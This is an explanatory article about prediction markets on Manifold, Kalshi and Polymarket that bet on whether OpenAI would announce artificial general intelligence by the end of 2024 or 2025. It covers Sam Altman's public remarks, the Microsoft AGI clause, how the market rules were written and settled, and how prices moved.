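# Prediction markets on whether OpenAI would declare artificial general intelligence by the end of 2024 or 2025

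## What were people betting on, and what had Sam Altman said?

Between 2023 and 2025, people on several prediction markets bet on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would announce that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Some bets ran to the end of 2024 and others to the end of 2025. OpenAI made no qualifying announcement by either date. Polymarket's real-money contract *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* (2023) resolved No on 31 December 2024. Yes shares in the 2025 version sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks such contracts.

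OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to declaring AGI in September 2026, eight months too late for these bets. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But he avoided a formal declaration. When the question came up, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

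### How the markets work

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose the event is "OpenAI announces AGI by 31 December 2025" and a YES share costs 30 cents. The share pays $1 if the announcement comes in time and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower can buy a NO share for about 70 cents. Buying YES pushes its price up, buying NO pushes it down, and trading slows when neither side sees a bargain. People therefore read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. Manifold, one of the sites covered here, explained the idea in its early days with a simple wager. If one person stakes $70 on an outcome against another's $30, and the winner takes the $100, the stakes imply a 70% chance.

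A market's price is a less reliable estimate of probability when few people are trading, because one person with a strong opinion can move it a long way.

Three sites carried the questions. On Manifold, people bet with mana, a play currency that Manifold says can't be converted to cash. They compete for standing and the satisfaction of having been right. According to an older guide on the EA Forum, new users got 500 mana free, and 100 mana bought a one-dollar charitable donation. Anyone can write a question. According to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*, the person who wrote it usually also resolves it, which means declaring the outcome so that the winning side gets paid, but the company can overrule the creator or void the market.

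Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange that deals in dollars, while Polymarket's traders stake USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. Odds Reference, a guide to these platforms, suggests that a political question might draw the equivalent of a few hundred dollars on Manifold and millions on Polymarket. But it also finds that Manifold's prices stay reasonably close to the real-money ones on prominent questions.

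### Building AGI and announcing it

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The standard is demanding, since a chatbot that beats most lawyers at an exam has not outperformed people at most paid work. But it is also loose, because OpenAI attached no test to it and did not specify whether physical labour counts, how much of the economy makes "most", or who would check.

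Because of that looseness, it matters a great deal whether a question is about AGI existing or about OpenAI saying so. An arrival market resolves YES if AGI exists by a given date, whoever builds it and whatever they say about it. An announcement market resolves YES if OpenAI says it has AGI, whether or not it does. Either outcome can be more likely than the other. A trader who gives AGI a 3% chance of existing by the end of 2025 might still pay 8 cents for YES on an announcement if she thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will claim AGI prematurely. Another trader might think AGI quite likely and still bet against an announcement because OpenAI's lawyers would want a say. The lawyers had some reason to want one, since Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose access to the company's models once AGI was achieved, according to a January 2025 report in TIME.

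A company can also start to talk and plan as though it has achieved AGI, or nearly has, without claiming so. Much of what Altman said over the following year fits this description, which makes it hard to settle bets on whether OpenAI declared AGI.

### The Y Combinator interview

On 8 November 2024, the startup incubator Y Combinator published a video interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conducted by its current head, Garry Tan. Near the end, Tan asked, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" The transcript of Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024) continues, "AGI? Yeah. Excited for that." Altman then seems to ask himself the question again, and answers that he is probably having a child and is more excited about that than he has ever been about anything.

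Two transcripts of the exchange are in circulation, neither with speaker labels, and both print "AGI?" with a question mark. The question mark is weak evidence of how the word was spoken, because one transcript is openly machine-generated and the two disagree about the next line (one has "probably a kid", the other "growing a kid"). Press accounts attribute the word to Altman and present it as a flat answer.

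There is a fair case that Altman's answer was a forecast. The second half of Tan's question, "What's to come?", was about what would happen. Altman expected the child in 2025, so it would be natural to read the other item on his list as something he expected that year too. He had also been optimistic throughout, telling Tan that things would go a lot faster than people appreciated and that for the first time "we actually know what to do".

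But in his next sentence, Altman said that getting from there to AGI would still take "a huge amount of work", with "some known unknowns", and that it would be hard and take a while. This suggests he did not expect to finish within fourteen months. He was also vague about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When Tan brought up Altman's recent claim that it might be thousands of days away, he answered "Maybe", called it a hope or a guess, and allowed that the work could hit an unexpected obstacle.

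He also told Tan that AGI had become a "badly overloaded word", so OpenAI had replaced it with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents that carry out longer tasks, innovators that can do the work of a scientist, and systems that do the work of a whole organisation. He thought OpenAI had reached the second level earlier that year with its model o1, and he expected it to reach the third quickly. He had thought the fourth would need new ideas, but a demonstration at a recent hackathon had made him more hopeful. In it, a startup's software repeatedly improved an aircraft wing section until it produced competitive lift. Because these more considered remarks put OpenAI at level two of five, his famous answer is easier to read as naming what he was working on when asked what he was looking forward to. Either way, he did not say that OpenAI would announce anything.

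The press mostly treated Altman's one-word answer as a dated forecast. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year*, described him as "almost flippant" in suggesting that AGI would arrive within the next calendar year, and called the remark a "proclamation". Her article also includes a remark that fits badly with that forecast. Days earlier, on the podcast 20VC, Altman had said that in five years people would look back and say the AGI moment "came and went", and that society would have changed surprisingly little. On 25 November, *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* (Robb, 2024) reported that Altman thought AGI was achievable by 2025 and that the rest was purely an engineering problem. Robb did not believe it himself and thought even ten years might be too short.

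### What Altman said next

TIME quotes a December 2024 remark in which Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". In "Reflections", a blog post published on 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". People cited that sentence most often over the following months. It did not claim that OpenAI had already built AGI, and his prediction for 2025, in the next sentence, was more modest. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. He then wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had more or less achieved AGI.

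In a long Bloomberg interview published the same day, Altman said AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's term as president, which runs to January 2029. That is close to the five years he had mentioned on 20VC. Both statements allow for 2025 without singling it out, and they are better evidence of what he expected than his answer to Tan. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". When pressed on what would qualify, he said he had no precise answer yet, but that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer, as Keegan (2025) relates in *Altman*. That test covers only one occupation, not most economically valuable work. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* covered the interview and stated in its headline that OpenAI's new model had passed the "AGI threshold", but it also quoted Altman's hope that the five levels would replace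 the question "is it AGI, or is it not AGI?"

Two weeks later Altman tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. OpenAI employees had been posting excited hints about their new reasoning models, and the writer Gwern Branwen had speculated that the company might have reached the point where its AI could improve itself. On 20 January Altman wrote on X: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He asked people to cut their expectations by "100x", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. This was his least ambiguous statement of the period, and he was the one person who could have settled most of the bets the other way by announcing that OpenAI had AGI.

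In 2025, Altman continued to hint that AGI was close. In a February post, "Three Observations", he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. He called AGI "weakly defined", but defined it roughly as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That is a much lower bar than the Charter's, which requires AGI to "outperform" humans at most economically valuable work. In a footnote, he wrote that he did not mean to alter the terms of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. In June, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and asked readers to think how having "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020. He did not claim in either post that OpenAI had AGI.

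The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 was the obvious occasion for OpenAI to claim AGI that year. Altman instead told reporters that the model was not AGI, though it was "a significant step along the path", according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025). His reason was that GPT-5 could not keep learning from new things once it was in use, an ability he considered part of AGI. In a fuller version of the remark, published by Windows Central, he called the model "generally intelligent" but still missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". The Manifold question *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025) resolved NO the day after the release. That same week, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", a comment that *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) discusses.

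Altman came closest to claiming that OpenAI had built AGI on the Big Technology podcast, two weeks before the end of 2025. The host's page for the episode, Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, is dated 18 December. "We never defined that," Altman said of AGI, although OpenAI's Charter contains a definition. He then proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". The quotation appears in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. The last remark would be a claim on its own, but in context it was part of a suggestion about how people might agree to talk, and he immediately went on to describe a "fuzzy period" in which "some people think we have and more people think we have".

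## What did the Manifold markets ask, and who would decide?

Whether remarks like these could win a bet depended on the question's wording. The most debated Manifold question was *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, created by the user firstuserhere. By July 2025, it had about 1,800 traders and Ṁ1 million in trades.

This "hint at" market opened about a year before the Y Combinator interview. One trader commented early on that OpenAI's board had gone from six members to four "today", so the comment is from 17 November 2023, the day the board dismissed Altman. Nobody mentioned the interview in the comments visible on Manifold on 29 November 2024, three weeks after it.

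### The rules of the "hint at" market

firstuserhere adopted the Charter's definition of AGI, and would have switched to another only if OpenAI's board, or some other body able to amend the Charter, proposed one. A direct claim by OpenAI to have AGI meant YES. So did a hint, which firstuserhere described as "actions that were otherwise reserved for the special case of having achieved AGI". The example in the rules concerned Microsoft, which held licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). If OpenAI withheld one particular state-of-the-art system from those licences while the partnership otherwise carried on much as before, that would be a hint. firstuserhere admitted that nobody could define "hint at" in advance, promised to judge it subjectively, and undertook not to trade in the market.

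A trader called alextes sold an entire NO position because alextes thought that withholding some IP from Microsoft proved nothing about AGI. firstuserhere replied that the criteria included hints because OpenAI might claim AGI privately rather than publicly. A public claim was easy to judge, but a private one had to be inferred from OpenAI triggering a clause that it would trigger only if it had AGI. For example, if the board concluded that a new model was AGI and told Microsoft that the licence didn't cover it, there might be no press release, but the market could still resolve YES if news of the exclusion got out. firstuserhere added that the criteria would have to change if OpenAI ever began withholding IP for other reasons. alextes was satisfied and bet Ṁ1,000 on NO.

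In another reply, firstuserhere said that OpenAI would still count if it were renamed, as Facebook did after becoming Meta. They added that the answer would be NO if the company dissolved and its teams scattered.

Under one looser rule, a "weak claim to AGI" would also count if OpenAI made it through "official actions or statements". Most of the later disputes were about how much weight to give the words "or statements". By January 2025 the title had changed to include "[read description]" after "hint at", presumably because people were betting on the everyday meaning of the phrase.

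### The AGI clause

The example in the rules worked only if firstuserhere understood OpenAI's contract with Microsoft correctly. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traces the relevant terms, usually called the AGI clause. He starts with OpenAI's July 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment, which said OpenAI intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it is 36 pages long and defines AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words.

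OpenAI's website used to say that the board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". firstuserhere pasted that passage into the market's rules, and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes it too. Microsoft otherwise had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that the only risk to that access was a decision by OpenAI's board.

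On those terms, the "hint at" market was sensibly designed, since one identifiable body would make the decision and outsiders might notice its commercial effects. But the terms also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI that had nothing to do with its technology. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's sole authority to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and mentions reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. If OpenAI might use the clause to bargain with Microsoft, a declaration is weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI believed it had AGI.

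In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test was added to the old definition and did not replace it, as many people had thought, so a system would still have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A board could argue that a system had the "ability to generate" the profits before the money came in, but that would have been hard to argue by the end of 2025.

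The Information attributed the profit test to an agreement made in 2023, the year of the market's earliest known comments, though traders discussed it as a change in the agreement. The test may therefore have applied, unpublished, for most or all of the time the market was open, while firstuserhere relied on a web page that didn't mention it. Knowing about the test should have made traders think an exclusion less likely, but more meaningful if it happened. The test had no direct bearing on a public claim, since a contract with Microsoft doesn't stop Altman from saying "we have AGI" in public.

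The Decoder also reports a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was right, the example in the market's rules could never have happened. The claim is hard to reconcile with Holmes and colleagues' account, in which the board could cut Microsoft off.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms on 28 October 2025, nine weeks before the market's deadline. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now include models built after AGI. Microsoft could no longer lose a product because of a declaration, so the example in the market's rules was obsolete.

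A declaration would still have had other effects if the panel verified it. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran to 2030. Those research rights covered models meant only for internal use. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. Making a declaration for the panel to verify was therefore still something OpenAI would do only if it was claiming to have AGI. The market was about what OpenAI claimed, so a declaration should have been enough for YES even if the panel rejected it. It is unclear how the panel would have judged a declaration, because the companies had not disclosed its members, its criteria or even what they meant by AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* complained.

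The October agreement also removed OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's IP rights. This exclusion from the licence has no connection with AGI, and it is the sort of case for which firstuserhere had promised to revise the criteria. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes the October 2025 reorganisation and no longer contains the explanation of the clause that firstuserhere copied.

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. Two months later they changed the deal, and Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would continue through 2032 on a non-exclusive basis and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder states this outright.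 The change came too late to affect bets on 2025, but firstuserhere had also linked to a version of the market with a later deadline. For that version, it appears that OpenAI can no longer hint at AGI through its deal with Microsoft and would have to say something.

### Which events would have counted as a hint?

Traders read "hint" in two ways. On the narrow reading, OpenAI hints at AGI only when it invokes the AGI clause, directly or in effect. On the broad reading, an official statement is enough if it suggests that OpenAI thinks it has AGI. The words "or statements" and the ordinary sense of the title support the broad reading. The narrow reading is better supported because it fits the only example in the rules and firstuserhere's explanation of why hints were included.

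The first big test came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. In the comments on Manifold, one trader thought this might count because, the trader said, OpenAI had brought in the benchmark's creator to announce that o3 beat human performance on it. Another, Bayesian, called the result "incredibly impressive" but replied that OpenAI was claiming human level only in some domains, and offered to put Ṁ5,000 on NO if the price reached 50%. A third called it a borderline hint but doubted that it met the written criteria. The case for YES is weak because AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every model, so doing so is not an action reserved for AGI, even when the benchmark has "AGI" in its name.

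Two weeks later a trader quoted Altman's line that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and bought Ṁ120 of YES. Someone replied that AI agents, which Altman had predicted in the same passage, are not AGI. A more direct objection is that knowing how to build AGI is different from having built it. Altman also wrote the sentence on his personal blog, so it is debatable whether it was an official OpenAI statement.

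The broad reading set no clear limit on what could count as a declaration. Traders also proposed a tweet by an OpenAI employee, which the proposer thought was "definitely a joke", and a post by the X account of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded, though another trader pointed out that the post said only "AGI is coming". One trader asked whether "the stuff about strawberries" would have counted in 2024, referring to the months of teasing before the release of o1, which had been code-named Strawberry. The trader thought the result was lacklustre.

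It was harder to say how a market should resolve if OpenAI invoked the clause simply to get out of its contract. By late November 2024, traders were discussing an article that, by one trader's summary, suggested executives might do this. That trader thought such a move should "clearly not" lead to a YES. The complaint in another comment was that the ambiguous wording allowed a YES even if the consensus was that OpenAI had not achieved AGI.

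If OpenAI had invoked the clause, even with an ulterior motive, YES would have been the sounder decision. firstuserhere had said that the question was whether OpenAI would claim to have AGI by OpenAI's definition, not firstuserhere's, and to invoke the clause OpenAI would have had to claim, truthfully or not, that some system met the definition. The complaint still has some merit, because firstuserhere treated use of the clause as a sign of a private claim and assumed that OpenAI would use it in no other circumstances. An ulterior motive undermines that assumption. If the two companies had merely negotiated some technology out of the licence without mentioning AGI, the answer should have been NO.

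In early 2025, a trader called Primer asked the others how the profit test would apply if OpenAI claimed AGI with profits below $100 billion, or if profits passed $100 billion without any claim. Another trader, jack, said that a literal claim was "a clear yes". He thought that profits without a claim would mean NO unless OpenAI also took some action connected with the clause. Both answers follow from the rules, because the Charter's definition has no profit figure in it and a private contract doesn't amend the Charter. But jack was only a trader giving an opinion, and the person entitled to answer had left.

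### The missing judge

firstuserhere had deleted their account by the end of November 2024, as traders' comments from that time show. The rules depended on that person's judgement more than most, and with more than a year to run the market had nobody in charge of it. One trader had been fairly confident that firstuserhere cared about actual AGI and wouldn't have resolved YES on a contractual manoeuvre, but had no idea how literally a substitute would take the wording. Another suggested that Manifold should auction off markets that had lost their owners.

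The decision fell to Manifold's moderators, who are volunteers and staff with the power to resolve other people's questions. Manifold's moderation rules let them resolve an inactive creator's market if the outcome is obvious. If the criteria are unclear, they first try to reach the creator. If they can't, three out of three moderators must agree that the case leans far enough one way, normally about a week after the market closes. If they don't agree, the market resolves N/A, which cancels it and returns people's stakes. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* warns that abandoned questions with vague criteria might resolve this way. It also says creators should clarify their criteria when events make the original ones unworkable, as happened in October 2025, but a creator whose account has been deleted can't do that.

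In January 2025 Primer asked the moderators to share their thinking in advance. Primer wrote that people were betting on how a moderator would judge what the creator, or perhaps most of the traders, had understood the market to mean, or would have understood it to mean if they had known about the profit test.

The price could therefore reflect traders' guesses about how the moderators would rule. In an invented example, a trader thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI plainly claims AGI, a 30% chance of something murky, and a 65% chance of nothing relevant. She guesses that in a murky case the moderators would agree on YES a fifth of the time, fail to agree a fifth of the time, and otherwise settle on NO. Her total chance of YES is 5% plus 6%, or 11%. There is also a 6% chance of N/A, in which case she gets her stake back, so a fair price for YES is 11 divided by 94, or about 12%. That is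 more than twice what her estimate of a plain claim alone would justify, and the difference comes from how she expects the moderators to handle murky cases, not from whether she expects AGI.

### Simpler questions

Other Manifold users wrote questions that needed less interpretation. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* is based on what its description calls a "low-confidence prediction" by the journalist Kevin Roose on the 3 January 2025 episode of *Hard Fork*, a podcast he co-hosts. It resolves YES if OpenAI "or a top OpenAI executive", such as Altman or Brockman, claims during the year to have achieved AGI. The criteria don't mention hints or Microsoft. When one trader argued that OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it had made $100 billion, another correctly replied that for this market "they just have to claim it".

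Roose's question is easier to satisfy in one respect, because an executive's word is enough. Brockman's statement of personal belief in September 2026 would have made a strong case for YES under these rules if he had made it a year earlier. In the "hint at" market, traders could have disputed whether a personal belief was an official statement. But Roose's question doesn't define AGI and has no rule for offhand or conditional remarks, and Altman's "okay, fine, we built AGIs" in December 2025 was both offhand and conditional.

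The user WilliamGunn wrote a much narrower question about GPT-5. It would resolve YES only if OpenAI stated "on release" that the model had achieved AGI, in a press release, a blog post or a statement from a key executive. A claim made a month later would not have counted. The question could therefore be decided quickly and clearly, but it covered only one model's release, and Manifold recorded only 16 traders.

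RemNi, another user, ran a long series of arrival markets with identical criteria and a different deadline for each year. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* is one of them, and the series includes "before 2025", whose deadline was the end of 2024, and "before 2026". RemNi describes AGI as able in theory to perform any intellectual task a human can, and requires that such a system be "created and publicly announced" by the deadline, by any developer. The announcement requirement makes these markets a little stricter than a pure arrival market, since an AGI kept secret in a laboratory would not count. An announcement alone is not enough either. If OpenAI had claimed AGI in 2025 and nobody had believed it, Roose's question could have resolved YES while RemNi's resolved NO.

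Manifold also had a market on the possibility of a secret AGI. *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025* resolves YES if it emerges by the end of 2025 that a major lab believed it had AGI internally before October 2023. The market was based on a tweet that its author later deleted. A lab's private belief is close to what firstuserhere was trying to detect through the Microsoft contract, but this market requires someone to reveal that belief publicly. One trader bet on YES partly because some people already regarded GPT as AGI, and one of them might well work at a lab.

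None of these questions names the Y Combinator interview as its source. Neither does *When will a real money prediction market about OpenAI announcing AGI*, a Manifold question from an account called ManifoldAI that was already open in September 2024, two months before the interview. It resolves to the period in which a heavily traded real-money market on an OpenAI announcement first stays above 90% for 30 days, with no dip lasting more than 24 hours. ManifoldAI initially listed two such markets, Kalshi's and Polymarket's, both of which then had a 2024 deadline.

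## How did Kalshi and Polymarket put the question, and how did the odds compare?

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two real-money sites on ManifoldAI's list, offered simpler contracts than the "hint at" market. Their contracts had no rule about hints and paid out only if OpenAI announced that it had AGI.

### The real-money terms

Kalshi filed its contract with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The regulator's record, CFTC's *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024), lists the contract as "certified" on 5 January 2024. Certification means that the exchange itself vouches for the contract's legality, so it doesn't show that the regulator approved the wording.

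Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that also gives access to Kalshi's contracts, lists a version of the AGI contract that runs to the end of 2029. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it resolves to Yes "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". The rule is one sentence long and doesn't define AGI. A market on an announcement doesn't need a definition, because traders only need to know whether OpenAI called something it had built AGI.

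Kalshi's contract on the release of GPT-4.5, certified 17 days after its AGI contract, gives an idea of the fuller terms behind a one-sentence rule like the AGI one. In *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024), the evidence that counts is "press releases and communications from OpenAI". Kalshi capped each member's possible loss at $25,000, allowed prices only between 1 and 99 cents, and kept the right to review the outcome before paying. A test version of GPT-4.5 would count, as would a release to paying customers only, but a model called GPT-5 would not. The AGI rule doesn't list borderline cases like these, although whether a company has announced AGI is much easier to dispute than whether it has released a product.

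Polymarket used the same text for 2024 and 2025, changing only the year. Its contracts resolved to Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced that it had created an AGI. The main evidence was official information from OpenAI or its representative, but Polymarket would also use "a consensus of credible reporting". It is fairly clear that Altman, as a representative, could trigger a Yes by announcing AGI in an interview, without a press release. The role of reporting is less clear. It was probably meant to help establish what OpenAI had announced, so a newspaper's opinion that OpenAI had built AGI should not have been enough.

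The 2024 contract drew more interest than its successor, even though Altman's "AGI" answer was about 2025. The 2024 contract had 3,032 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI in 2024*, while Struct's figures for the 2025 contract are about 1,000 traders and $358,000. Fewer people bet real money on the 2025 question at Polymarket than bet play money in Manifold's "hint at" market.

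Kalshi later opened a contract on whether any company would announce AGI, with much stricter rules. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Terms such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't qualify. The list of verbs omits "built" and "created", though rejecting "we have built AGI" for that reason would be perverse. Evidence for the outcome can come from the company itself, filings with the US securities regulator, or any of 19 news organisations.

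The any-company contract also bars trading by anyone who works for one of its sources or has material information that isn't public. The sources include "company", so this seems to exclude AI companies' staff. The ban matters more for an announcement than for most events, because employees may know about it weeks ahead. In December 2025, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* described companies rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

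The table shows how the three real-money rules apply to four things that OpenAI or its staff might say or do, and includes the "hint at" rules for contrast.

| Statement or event | Kalshi, OpenAI | Polymarket | Kalshi, any company | Manifold, "hint at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We know how to build AGI" | No | No | No | Probably no |
| An employee jokes about having AGI | No | No | No | Probably no |
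| A top executive says "we have AGI" | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| OpenAI withholds a model from Microsoft as AGI but claims nothing in public | No | Probably no | No | Yes |

The executive's statement would only probably count on Kalshi, because both of its contracts require the company to make the announcement. A chief executive who says "we have AGI" at a product launch is clearly speaking for the company, but the case is weaker if he says on a podcast that he personally thinks so. In the last row, journalists might well find out about the exclusion, and a Polymarket trader could then cite the clause on credible reporting. But the reports would be about a private decision, and the contract still required an announcement.

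Only the last row clearly separates the "hint at" market from the others. On any given day, its price should therefore have been at least as high as theirs, with any gap reflecting the chance that OpenAI would invoke the AGI clause quietly. One trader thought in late 2024 that OpenAI wouldn't do that before it finished moving to a new corporate structure. The move finished in October 2025, so if the trader was right, about nine weeks were left that year for a quiet declaration.

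### How the "hint at" price moved

Copies of the market's page give its price on five dates between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Date | Price of YES | Total mana traded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | 30% | Ṁ840,000 |
| 15 December 2024 | 24% | Ṁ860,000 |
| 17 January 2025 | 33% | Ṁ920,000 |
| 22 February 2025 | 22% | Ṁ950,000 |
| 10 July 2025 | 19% | Ṁ1 million |

The earliest of these prices is from three weeks after the Y Combinator interview, so they don't show whether Altman's answer moved the market. The comments on Manifold include a purchase of YES at 21%, probably from early 2024 or before, so the price had once been lower. Somebody later asked "why is this spiking, did I miss something", so people watching the market couldn't always tell what had moved it.

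Price changes may often have had no particular reason behind them. In late December a bet of Ṁ750 on NO lowered the price from 22% to 21%, and around mid-January another bet of the same size lowered it from 32% to 31%. At that rate, unopposed bets totalling Ṁ4,500 would have been enough to cause the six-point fall between 29 November and 15 December. That is $45 at the old rate of 100 mana to a dollar of charitable donations. The visible comments on Manifold are the same on both dates and don't explain the fall. The passing of time would account for about one point of it, because OpenAI had 16 fewer days to make a claim.

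The rise to 33% by 17 January has only a weak connection to the most obvious event, OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December. Comments on Manifold about whether the announcement counted as a hint appear beside purchases of Ṁ5,000 and Ṁ1,000 of YES, which were large bets for this market. But trades at 21% to 23% come after those comments and before one about the new year. If the comments are in date order, as they seem to be, any jump that o3 caused had disappeared within about ten days.

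Most of the rise must then have happened in the first half of January. Altman's "Reflections" post appeared on 5 January, and the rumours of a secret AGI spread in the following days. The post evidently influenced the trader who quoted it while buying YES, but that Ṁ120 purchase would have moved the price by only a fraction of a point. The rumours fit the timing at least as well as the post does. Nolan says they had gone viral by 20 January, when Altman denied them.

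That denial came three days after the 33% reading, and by 22 February the price was down to 22%. None of the visible comments mentions the denial, though a flat denial from the chief executive could naturally have lowered the price. The only explanation a trader gave was Stargate, the huge data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January. The trader, who had put Ṁ500 on NO at 25%, wrote that it "vaguely implies a pretty slow timeline", presumably because a company about to finish AGI would have less need of data centres that take years to build. Another Manifold trader drew the opposite conclusion from that month's news, predicting that competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek would push OpenAI to reach AGI "around May", but bet only Ṁ10.

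Manifold's price for a claim by the end of the year fell only from 22% on 22 February to 19% on 10 July. If traders had thought in February that a claim was equally likely to come in any remaining week, and nothing had since changed their minds, the price should have fallen to about 13% by July, with no claim made and a little over half of that time left. Traders may have been expecting something from GPT-5, which came out in August, or they may have stopped paying attention. Manifold's separate question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI on release stood at 9% in July, but it had only 12 traders and Ṁ288 of bets at the time, too little to help much in deciding between the two explanations.

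### Announcement and arrival in February 2025

In early February 2025, Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement that year was 27%, and Kalshi's was 24%. RemNi's market on Manifold gave a 14% chance that AGI would arrive before 2026. An announcement was thus nearly twice as likely as arrival, which makes sense only if traders gave OpenAI a substantial chance of announcing AGI without having it, at least by RemNi's standard. The size of that chance can be worked out, because the chance of an announcement has two parts:

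P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

If the 14% is the chance of AGI, and OpenAI would be certain to announce AGI if it arrived, those cases account for 14 of Polymarket's 27 percentage points. The other 13 must come from the 86% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive, which implies about a 15% chance of an announcement in those cases (13 divided by 86). The same calculation with Kalshi's price gives about 12%. These are minimum figures, because AGI might come from another company, such as Google, and leave OpenAI with nothing to announce. If OpenAI announced AGI in only half of the cases where it arrived, Polymarket's price would imply a 23% chance of an announcement without AGI.

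OpenAI had reasons to make such an announcement, including publicity and its negotiations with Microsoft. It could also have honestly disagreed with RemNi by applying a lower standard. Even so, a 15% chance of a premature announcement within eleven months seems high for a company whose chief executive had said publicly two weeks earlier that it hadn't built AGI. One Manifold trader was already "waiting for the inevitable" argument that base rates alone put the chance at 1%, since no company had ever announced AGI. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few companies had ever been in a position to make a believable claim. But it is still a fair reason to ask what other evidence traders had.

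The two groups were answering different questions, so the gap between 14% and 27% can't show whether Manifold's play-money traders were more cautious than real-money traders. A fair test would need the same wording and deadline on both kinds of site on the same day. The closest available comparison is with Manifold's own announcement markets. The "hint at" price was 33% in mid-January and 22% in late February, closer to the real-money prices than to RemNi's 14%. In Roose's market, which accepted a claim by any top executive, the price was 23% until a single Ṁ500 bet on NO took it to 15%, according to comments on Manifold. A bet of that size would have moved the "hint at" market by less than a point. Roose's market had so few traders that its price could have gone from Polymarket's level to RemNi's within a day without any news.

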